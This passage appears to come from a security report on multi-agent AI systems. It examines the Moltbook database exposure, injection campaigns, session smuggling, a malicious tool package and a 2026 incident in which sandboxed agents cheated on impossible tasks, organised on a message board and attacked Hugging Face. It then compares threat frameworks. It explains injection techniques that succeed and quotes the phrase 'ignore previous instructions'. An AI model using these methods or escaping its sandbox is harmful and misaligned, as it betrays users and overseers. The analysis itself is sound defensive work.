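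Moltbook kept its posts, accounts and private messages in one database. The site's public web code contained a key to that database, according to *Hacking Moltbook* by Wiz, one of the security teams that found the fault. Publishing such a key is safe if the database also has rules about what each visitor may read and change. Moltbook's database had none, so anyone with the key could read and change everything in it. The site's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of its code.

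### Edited posts, stolen tokens and unlimited accounts

Wiz tested the write access by changing the title and text of a live post. Anyone could have done the same to any post without logging in, which is a channel attacker's power. Unlike the attacker in He and colleagues' experiments, who reached the links into a single agent, this one would have reached a shared store and could have changed a post from the day before without intercepting it in transit.

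If the agents had signed their posts with keys kept off the server, readers could have detected the change. Without signatures, only the author was likely to notice, and only if it looked at the post again. *Form Without Function* reports that 91% of authors on Moltbook never returned to a thread they had started, judging by their posts and comments. The checklist did not include an instruction to return until about 1 March.

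The database also held 1.5 million API tokens. Anyone who copied an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. Karlof and Wagner would have counted an outsider who did this as an insider, but the real agent keeps its account and may go on posting honestly alongside the impostor.

The attacker could also have read 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook.

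Finally, anybody could join as often as they liked. Gal Nagli of Wiz said he could register a million agents in minutes (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). The database listed about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI. An attacker can register accounts this way without stealing or altering anything. Their agents are insiders from the start, and there can be enough of them to exceed any limit on the number of liars a system can tolerate.

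Some operators ran large groups of accounts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), another study of the platform, found signs of coordination among 3,734 agents, 13.7% of those it examined. One operator controlled 141 accounts whose names were variants of "coalition_node".

| Exposure | What an attacker could do | Adversary | What Moltbook changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writable posts | Rewrite any agent's post under its name | Channel attacker | Blocked write access, 1 February |
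| Readable tokens | Post and send messages as any agent | Outsider posing as a participant | Closed the token tables, 31 January |
| Unlimited registration | Add any number of its own agents | Insider | Limited what new agents may do, 8 February |

### Closing one exposure left the others open

Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer on the evening of 31 January and published a timeline of the repairs.

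| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing rules |
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables of agents, owners and administrators |
| 00:13 | It closes private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still edit posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks editing |
| 01:00 | It closes the last exposed tables |

So for 75 minutes, outsiders could no longer read the tokens but could still rewrite every post. A defender who saw the problem only as leaked credentials could have stopped work at 23:29. A defender could also make the reverse mistake of blocking edits but leaving the tokens in place. Any tokens already copied would keep working until the platform replaced them, and Wiz's timeline lists no replacement.

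Moltbook took longer to address registration, and did so only partly. From 8 February, it limited each new agent to three posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours. According to *Form Without Function*, the average new agent's first-day activity fell from 32.9 actions to 4.0. But the limits applied to each account, so one owner with 88 new accounts could still publish 264 posts on the first day. The number of new agents rose from 24,478 in the week before the change to 68,629 in the week after.

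On 25 February Moltbook added a maths puzzle that an agent had to solve before its post became visible. The share of posts flagged as spam then rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The same update loosened the rules on following other agents, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase. Solving a puzzle also does not show who owns an account or how many other accounts the owner has.

The repairs also did not stop whoever controls the checklist on Moltbook's server from giving instructions to every agent that fetches it. Daily posts fell by 48% after the platform rewrote the file around 1 March to tell agents not to post merely because time had passed. Wiz did not report access to that file, but an intruder who could edit it would have had a wider reach than one who could edit posts.

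### What attackers are known to have done on Moltbook

There is no evidence that anyone exploited the exposed data before the repair, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent social network Moltbook left millions of credentials publicly exposed* (2026). This is limited reassurance, because the researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the same fault independently and others may have too. Wiz writes that the exposure raises questions about all the posts, votes and reputation scores from that period.

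There is much better evidence of attackers who simply used their accounts. Simula Research Laboratory's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counted 506 prompt injections among 22,614 posts and comments from 28 to 31 January, about 2%. One actor made 61% of the attempts to inject API calls. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* found a much higher rate, 10.1% of 137,014 items. It gives 18.9% for an earlier, smaller sample, in which one agent wrote 27% of the injections. But the 4,209 injections it counted there are only 8.8% of that sample's 47,735 items, so the 18.9% must have been calculated from fewer items.

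These rates depend on when the researchers collected the posts and what they counted as an injection. *Agents in the Wild* searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found 5,105 matches in its category of attempts to manipulate agents, but such a search also catches posts that warn about the attack. None of the three studies counts how many agents obeyed an injection.

*Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, by the security research group Zenity Labs, describes an elaborate attempt in which an account drew agents in with a story about an abusive owner and a leaked cryptocurrency key. The account's other posts told readers how to set up a tool that would transfer their funds without asking for confirmation. Some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments. Zenity Labs could not confirm that any transfer took place. A researcher who posed as a bot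 for Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* also saw many injection attempts but no sign that attackers were taking over agents in bulk.

After the database repair, Zenity Labs ran its own campaign on the live site. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that posts from several accounts persuaded agents to open a harmless link. In less than a week, the link recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. The campaign demonstrated an insider attack, because the researchers had a hidden aim and used only the powers of ordinary members.

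In preliminary tests, the researchers tried injections on their own agents, which ran models including GPT-5.2 and Claude. Crude injections mostly failed, but posts written as stories or about how agents are configured did better. The researchers also upvoted their own posts, one of which had 35 upvotes, 14 of them from accounts they controlled.

The campaign shows that one group could steer many strangers' agents, but its success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored the link. Counting internet addresses is also not quite the same as counting agents. Opening a link is a small request, so the agents that did it might still have refused a larger one, such as sending money.

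### Hostile agents behind valid connections

Moltbook's agents were strangers on a public forum. Agents that use the Agent2Agent protocol usually connect because one needs the other's help, which gives a hostile partner a private conversation with its victim. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a demonstration of how to exploit this with an attack it calls agent session smuggling.

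In the demonstration, a user asks a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant passes the request to a research assistant run by the attacker. Before delivering the news, the research assistant sends the financial assistant several messages. In one version, it asks what look like clarifying questions until the financial assistant has revealed its instructions, its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In another, it gets the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user never asked for. An ordinary chat window would show the user only the news summary.

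The attacker in this "smuggling" case is an insider, because it is one of the two agents in the conversation rather than a third party slipping messages between them. The financial assistant itself connected to the attacker, and every message really comes from the agent named as its sender. Encryption and signature checks would therefore pass. Unit 42 says that signed Agent Cards prevent impersonation but not the subversion of a trusted agent. Its main recommendation is to have the user approve sensitive actions, such as a share purchase, on a screen that the model can't influence.

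Unit 42 found no flaw in the protocol and had not seen the attack in the wild. It considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents.

A hostile agent may not need a conversation to attack. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), also a demonstration by researchers, puts the instructions in the attacker's own Agent Card, which the victim's model reads when deciding which agent should get the work. A signature on such a card would be valid, because the provider that signed it also wrote the instructions.

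### A support ticket that recruited a stronger agent

The business software company ServiceNow sells a set of agents called Now Assist, which can find and call on one another. AppOmni, a security company, showed that a user with almost no permissions could exploit this ability. *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (The Hacker News, November 2025) reported the finding.

The attacker in AppOmni's test could create support tickets but not read other people's. They wrote instructions into the description of their own ticket. An administrator later asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent's job was only to read and summarise, but the attacker's instructions were to look for help if it needed any. The system found a second agent that could edit records, and that agent copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's, where the attacker could read it.

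The attack worked because the agents acted with the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. In other tests, AppOmni got the agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send confidential records out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

This attacker is an outside content author who has an account with the company's software but is not one of the agents and never touches their messages. The case closely resembles the web-page attack that Triedman and colleagues tested in the laboratory. Here, a widely sold product had the same weakness by default, because ServiceNow put agents deployed in the same place on one team and made them discoverable.

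AppOmni demonstrated the attack and reports no real victims. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation, so customers have to protect themselves. AppOmni advises them to require human approval for powerful tools and to keep agents that read tickets in a different team from agents that change records.

### Compromised tools

An attack on real users came from postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email through the mail service Postmark. The package was a tool server, a program that gives agents a tool through the widely used Model Context Protocol. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found that the first 15 versions worked properly, but the next one contained an extra line of code that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email.

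Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week and guessed that this meant 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025 and gives just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. The two download figures agree only if nearly all the downloads came within about a week. Since a download also doesn't guarantee a working installation, the size of the attack is unknown, although it certainly happened.

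A tool server handles what an agent sends, much like the model routers that Liu and colleagues tested, but it is not an agent and so isn't a participant. This one behaved like a channel attacker that only reads. Each email still arrived exactly as the agent wrote it, so it would have passed a signature check. The victims had installed the attacker's program themselves, and removing the package from the public catalogue did not uninstall it from their machines.

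Other malicious tools give an attacker control of the machine an agent runs on. Nolan cites a report of 14 OpenClaw add-ons that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. An attacker with this access could turn an honest owner's agent into an insider in any multi-agent system it belongs to.

### Agents that organised themselves

A large incident in July 2026 had no attacker behind it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) summarises the published investigations. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer security tasks, each in what was meant to be an isolated environment. Some had been given an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. They found one another through an internal software repository, and one of them opened a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages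 and files there, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack reached internal datasets and credentials.

Whether these agents were insiders depends on whom the threat model is meant to protect. Among themselves they were helpful colleagues answering a request, but to OpenAI they were authorised agents doing something it had not authorised, over a channel it had not assigned them.

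The researchers recreated the first step offline with 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 posted. In a larger run, a rule forbade the agents to message other workers, but 39 of the 50 without a key posted anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring, so the rule may not have caused the higher posting rate, but it failed to keep the agents off the board. The agents that held keys never looked at the board, so no keys were shared.

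### What incident reports leave out

Each case in this section shows either that an attacker could reach a certain position in a real product or that agents could cause harm without an attacker. The cases don't show how many attacks occur across all deployed systems or what share of them succeed.

Wang, Alam and colleagues gathered 199 verified incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an agent's own action caused harm or served an attacker. Researchers had staged 89 of them as demonstrations on released products, and 76 of those were prompt injections. But of the 72 that caused harm in the wild, only two were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. Typically, an agent doing its assigned job deleted the wrong database or emptied the wrong folder.

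The 199 incidents suggest that an operator today is more likely to suffer from an agent's ordinary mistake than from an injected instruction. Security researchers may therefore be worrying about the wrong thing, although a stolen message or a subtly wrong decision is harder to notice than a deleted database and may never be reported. Only eight of the incidents involved multi-agent systems, too few to say much about them.

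The collection has even less on channel attackers. It leaves out incidents caused by a vendor's own infrastructure, which would exclude an open database like Moltbook's, and none of its nine categories of cause covers messages altered on the way between agents. Such cases are missing partly because of these rules, so their absence is not evidence that they are rare.

Demonstrations of attacks also go out of date as models change. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 43 incidents in which an agent had followed untrusted instructions and ran them on five current models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of its sessions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28%. An attack that worked on a product in 2025 may therefore fail on the same product with a newer model, or work again if the operator switches to a cheaper one.

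Deployed systems also differ from the laboratory groups in their membership. Ju and colleagues studied one insider among a few honest agents that shared a task. On Moltbook, the agents had no common task, owners could register as many agents as they chose, and attackers gained influence through volume and their own votes as well as through argument. The consensus and accuracy figures from the experiments can't be applied to a platform like Moltbook.

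Operators could collect the missing evidence on channel attacks themselves. They would have to log every message where it is sent and again where another agent reads it, keep the two logs on separate systems, and compare them.

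## How surveys and security frameworks classify the two adversaries

Designers of multi-agent systems can start from a published list of threats instead of working out their own. Since late 2025, academics, security professionals and governments have all produced such lists. The lists cover both insiders and channel attackers, but many sort attacks by what goes wrong rather than by who causes it, so the two adversaries may share a category or be spread over several.

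### Four positions for an attacker

Yang and colleagues' September 2026 survey sorts attackers by what they control at the start. It draws on 197 works, mainly the 115 that were peer reviewed or had at least ten citations, and more selectively on 82 newer ones. The cases in the last column come from earlier sections.

| Position | What the attacker controls | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| External | Content or services outside the system | The author of a web page that an agent reads |
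| User | An authorised user's access | The person who hid instructions in a ServiceNow ticket |
| Member | One or more participants | D, when it lies about its calendar |
| Infrastructure | Shared components, such as the coordinator, the router or the stored state | Whoever can edit the board's storage |

The survey classifies attackers by the component they control, regardless of location. In the last row, the person who edits B's entry is an outsider with no agent in the group, but still holds an infrastructure position because the board's storage is part of the system. The external position covers only content and services outside the system. For the same reason, any stranger who found the key to Moltbook's database held an infrastructure position.

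An infrastructure attacker is not always a channel attacker, because the infrastructure position also includes the coordinator, which in many systems is itself an agent. An attacker who takes over the manager at the centre of a star network holds the same position as one who edits the board's storage, but can sign false messages with the manager's own key. Signatures stop the storage attacker but not the one who controls the manager, so a defender who knows only that the threat is an "infrastructure adversary" can't tell whether signatures will help.

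Yang and colleagues accept that position alone does not determine what an attacker can do, since one intruder in the infrastructure may be able to change the board and another only to read it. Attackers in different positions can also have the same power, as when a hostile cleaner agent, which is a member, and an intruder in the storage can both delete B's entry. A threat model therefore has to list attackers' powers separately from their position, along with the number of attackers working together. If the system starts new agents or changes permissions as it runs, the list has to change too.

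The survey traces each attack from its starting position, through the points where agents affect one another, to the resulting failure. Described this way, D's lie and the outsider's edit differ only in their starting position. In both, a false entry in shared state leads to a wrong group decision. The survey also groups recurring attacks into eight types. Rewriting messages belongs to "routing and role manipulation", which typically starts from either a member or an infrastructure attacker, so a defender who knows only the type of attack can't tell whether to investigate an agent or the channel.

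### What 44 evaluations tested

Of the 197 works, 44 mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. The survey's table records which positions each of them covers.

| Position | Evaluations that include it | Evaluations that include no other position |
|---|---|---|
| External | 10 | 1 |
| User | 15 | 2 |
| Member | 34 | 21 |
| Infrastructure | 10 | 1 |

Two further evaluations, both about privacy, have no explicit attacker. Only MESA, Li and colleagues' study of individual links, is limited to an infrastructure attacker. Seven, including Terrarium, cover both member and infrastructure attackers, but they do not necessarily compare the two on equal terms.

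In 42 of the 44 evaluations, group membership is fixed before the run begins. The other two let agents start new agents under a single administrator. These experiments therefore begin after the insider has joined, so they provide little evidence about how a group could keep an insider out or remove one. Those were the more urgent problems on Moltbook, where one owner could register any number of agents.

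Thirteen evaluations each calculate their own attack success rate, but Yang and colleagues found that they count different events. One study may count altered messages, another deceived agents and a third whole runs. This choice can greatly change the rate. If an attacker alters ten messages in a run, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing the harm, the attack succeeds on 10% of messages but in about 65% of runs. They recommend stating the unit in the name, as in "per-message" or "per-run" success rate, and defining the event that counts as a success. Even then, attacks from two studies can be ranked only if both studies use the same definitions.

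Only 18 of the 44 works report the exact number of participants, which is needed to compare a work's results with the limits from agreement theory.

There is also little evidence about what interaction adds to an attack. In 21 evaluations, the same attack could in principle be run on a single agent to see whether the group makes it worse, but only six made that comparison. An overlapping set of 36 evaluations studied effects that need several agents. For these, an experimenter can remove a link or change which agents communicate with each other, and 12 did something of this kind.

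Detailed logs are not enough on their own to show whether an agent or the channel is at fault. If agent B refuses a task, for example, an investigator has to know which text B was responding to before blaming either B or the channel. Twenty evaluations used full records of each run, but only one of them reported an explicit graph of which event depended on which.

### Why the number of papers is a poor guide to risk

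Insiders appear in more than three times as many evaluations as channel attackers, probably in part because they are easier to implement. Researchers can create an insider by changing one agent's system prompt, while a channel attack requires them to intercept traffic inside a framework that somebody else wrote. The ratio does not measure how often either one attacks real systems.

Papers also take time to collect citations, so a survey that gives most weight to established papers will be slow to reflect new attacks. Yang and colleagues warn that a vulnerability shown in an experiment is not necessarily common in deployed systems. Incident collections can't fully make up for these limits, because the one by Wang, Alam and colleagues left out failures in a vendor's own infrastructure, where many channel attacks would occur.

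The survey's categories are also broad. One benchmark, BAD-ACTS, falls under all four attacker positions, all eight types of attack and all seven kinds of failure. That may be accurate, but it doesn't show how thoroughly the benchmark covers each category, because a single test case counts the same as a full set of experiments.

### What a defence should state

Yang and colleagues also require explicit assumptions for defences. They describe each defence in five parts: the attack path it should interrupt, what it can observe, how and when it can intervene, what it has to trust, and how the system recovers if prevention fails. The table describes two defences from earlier sections in this way.

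| Part | Signed entries on the board | Expelling an agent that sends bad messages |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Altered or forged entries | False messages from a member |
| Observation | Each entry and its signature | Each agent's recent messages |
| Intervention | Software rejects the entry before a model reads it | The operator removes the agent after repeated violations |
| What it trusts | The private keys and the list of public keys | That each message reached the monitor as its sender wrote it |
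| Recovery | The author has to post the entry again | Somebody has to correct what the other agents already believe |

The fourth row shows why expulsion can remove the victim of a channel attack. The defence works as designed, but one of its assumptions no longer holds.

Blocking one path to a harm also leaves others open. For example, signatures don't stop D from lying. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish protecting one point from blocking every path to the harm.

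They found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention or containment. Removing an attacker does not remove what it has already placed in memories, documents or other agents' decisions. If A has noted that B's person is never free in the morning, repairing the board will not remove that note. A compromised agent may also have passed permissions to agents it started. To recover, the operator must find all of these remnants, revoke or correct them, and check that the protected property holds again.

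### OWASP's three categories

Security teams are more likely to use a list from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, than an academic survey. OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* on 9 December, after work by more than 100 contributors. Three of the ten categories apply most directly to insiders and channel attackers. The middle column quotes the project leaders' announcement of the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario. The last column paraphrases Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. Microsoft staff helped review the OWASP list.

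| Category | OWASP's announcement | Microsoft's summary |
|---|---|---|
| ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | "reshaped behaviour long after the initial interaction" | Corrupting what an agent stores, to bias its later reasoning and actions |
| ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | "Spoofed inter-agent messages misdirected entire clusters" | Faking, intercepting or changing messages where authentication or integrity checks are weak |
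| ASI10, Rogue Agents | "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" | Harmful behaviour by an agent that has drifted from its purpose or been compromised |

An edited blackboard entry could belong to either of the first two, because a blackboard is both a channel and a memory. Snyk's *Insecure Inter-Agent Communication*, a security company's lesson on ASI07, counts shared memory among the ways agents communicate. But PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, another company's summary, lists the poisoning of shared context under memory.

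They differ most clearly in how long the false information lasts. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post by a co-leader of the ASI06 entry, treats persistence as the central problem. Its example is a flaw that Cisco found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If a user copied a software project and approved installing a package it needed, hostile text would reach the agent's permanent memory and system prompt. The text could then influence later sessions, including work on other projects. Anthropic closed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt.

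In the meeting example, the outsider's change to B's entry is therefore primarily ASI07. The entry is a message to A, C and D, and the outsider could falsify it because nothing protected its integrity. If the agents discard the board after the meeting, only ASI07 applies. If they save the entry and use it to plan next week's meeting, ASI06 also applies, and repairing the board is no longer enough.

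However, ASI06 doesn't identify the adversary. D's signed lie could end up in A's memory just as easily as the outsider's edit and would do the same damage there. ASI06 describes what the attack corrupted, ASI07 the weakness it used, and ASI10 the behaviour of an agent.

Insiders are spread even more widely across the list, because it has separate categories for some of the ways an agent can turn against its group. Planted instructions that change an agent's goal belong to ASI01, stolen credentials to ASI03, and a tampered agent from another company to ASI04. Once the agent misbehaves, ASI10 may apply too. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* includes in this category unauthorised behaviour that continues after the original malicious source has gone. An agent whose owner built it to lie fits less well, because nobody compromised it and it has not drifted from its purpose.

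Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they give an example incident for most of them. The example for ASI06 is an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, and the one for ASI10 is a failure of Replit's coding agent. They give none for ASI07. Few channel attacks are documented elsewhere either, though such attacks may be harder to notice.

A team that relies on a category without asking who the attacker is can choose the wrong response. Microsoft cites the ability to disable or restrict an agent as a safeguard relevant to ASI07. That could stop a false message from spreading, but if an outsider edited B's entry, disabling B removes an honest agent and leaves the storage open to tampering.

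### Government guidance and a comparison of frameworks

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on 1 May 2026 (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026; CISA, 2026). It sorts risks into five groups, none of which corresponds to an adversary: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

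Both adversaries appear under structural risks, in separate entries. "Rogue agents" covers a compromised agent that spreads false information or exploits the group's trust and its methods of reaching consensus. "Communication" covers eavesdropping and messages that an attacker alters, replays or fakes. The two entries overlap, because the one on rogue agents lists "communication poisoning" as a possible cause. The insider also appears in other categories. Stolen identities are listed under privilege risks, and agents that an attacker uses as an "insider threat" are listed under behaviour risks.

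To protect the channel, the agencies recommend integrity and freshness checks on messages and signatures on commands. Against insiders, they recommend minimal permissions, a register of approved agents and ways to return an agent to an earlier working version. They also recommend logging all exchanges between agents and keeping the logs where the agents can't write to them. These logs would help an investigator tell the two adversaries apart.

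The agencies recommend that agents authenticate their calls with mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", which means that a sender can't later deny what it sent. Mutual TLS confirms the identity of both ends of a connection, but it doesn't provide non-repudiation, because A can prove to C what B said only if B signed the message itself.

Other measures protect against one adversary better than the other. The agencies suggest that agents prove they are running the expected code. This could expose an intruder who has replaced D's program, but not an owner who wrote a dishonest program. They also suggest reducing trust in agents that behave strangely, which may penalize the victim of a channel attack.

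The guidance recommends approval by several agents for decisions with moderate stakes, and also recommends human approval when the stakes are high. In Ju and colleagues' debates, one trained insider misled the honest majority, which is a reason for caution about relying on approval by several agents. The agencies' overall advice is stricter than any of these measures. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Scheduling a meeting may qualify, but giving an agent access to confidential tickets and the power to edit them would not.

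The agencies' guidance is expert advice illustrated with invented scenarios, so it includes no data on how well the measures work. The agencies also acknowledge that existing lists may miss attacks specific to agents.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, tried to measure such gaps in 16 security frameworks. They divided the field into nine categories, most of them based on a mechanism or weakness, such as memory poisoning, data leakage, and identity and provenance. They listed 193 threats across these categories and scored each framework against all of them. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, with 65.3% coverage.

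The 65.3% figure seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues' statement that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category. The two are consistent if 65.3% means an average score of 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 3, just below the paper's minimum of 2. On that scale, a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%. The list of threats is also uncertain, because a generative model proposed about 1,700 candidates and one certified specialist carried out the first review. The scores may help someone choose a framework to read, but a high score doesn't mean that a system built with that framework is safe.

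### Two threat models for one meeting

The classifications are more useful when a designer applies them to a particular system, such as the meeting example, in which A, B, C and D post their availability on a shared board. Suppose each agent signs its entries, a hash chain links the entries, and ordinary software picks the earliest time on all four lists. The goal is to meet at the earliest time that really suits all four people, which is 10:00.

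In the first threat model, an attacker has taken over D, but D's person is honest. In the second, all four agents are honest, but an outsider can write to the board's storage. The outsider holds none of the agents' keys and does not control the server that sends the board to its readers.

| | D is the insider | An outsider edits the board |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Member | Infrastructure |
| Powers | Post signed entries as D, or stay silent | Read, change, delete or add stored entries, but not sign them |
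| Reach | One entry, which can rule out any time | All four entries, and through them every reader |
| Knowledge | The selection rule, the posted entries and its own person's calendar | The selection rule and the posted entries |
| Persistence | Until the group removes or repairs D; the lie lasts as long as anyone reuses it | Until the operator closes the access; an edit lasts until someone replaces it |
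| Property to protect | D's entry matches its person's calendar | Readers get every entry as its author wrote it |
| What the defence assumes | Someone can check the calendar without relying on D | The keys are safe, readers have the right public keys and a recent head, and software checks both |
| Recovery | Repair or replace D, get the true times from its person, choose again and recheck D's earlier entries | Close the access, have the authors repost their entries, check them and choose again with the same four agents |

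The row on reach shows that counting liars is of little use here. The software accepts only a time that appears on every list, so D can veto 10:00 however many honest agents join, and each new agent is another that an attacker could take over. A majority rule would weaken D's veto, but it might choose a time when somebody really is busy.

If D posts last, it can read the other three lists and work out which lie will produce the time it wants. The agents could prevent this by first posting a hash of each entry combined with a secret random number, and revealing the entries only once all four hashes are on the board. D would then have to choose its lie without seeing the other lists. The lie "16" would still work here because the others happen to be free at 16:00. If one of them were not, D's lie would leave the group with no meeting.

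The first model depends heavily on D's person being honest. If that person told D to lie because they prefer afternoons, asking them would only confirm the lie. The group would need evidence from another source, such as a calendar kept by an employer. Without such evidence, the designer would have to settle for a weaker goal, such as finding a time that all four people say they can make.

The second model does not cover an outsider who only keeps the group from choosing a time. If that matters, availability must be added to the protected properties, and the design needs a second route for the entries. The model also stops applying if the outsider steals B's key or plants text that B obeys, in which case B's entries would need the same independent check as D's.

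The software could catch both of the original attacks by sending each person the availability listed under their name before the group books a time. The message would have to travel by a route that neither the agents nor the board's storage can change. D's person would see "16" and object, and B's person would object after the outsider's edit. The check takes each person a few seconds, and it fails if they approve the message without reading it.
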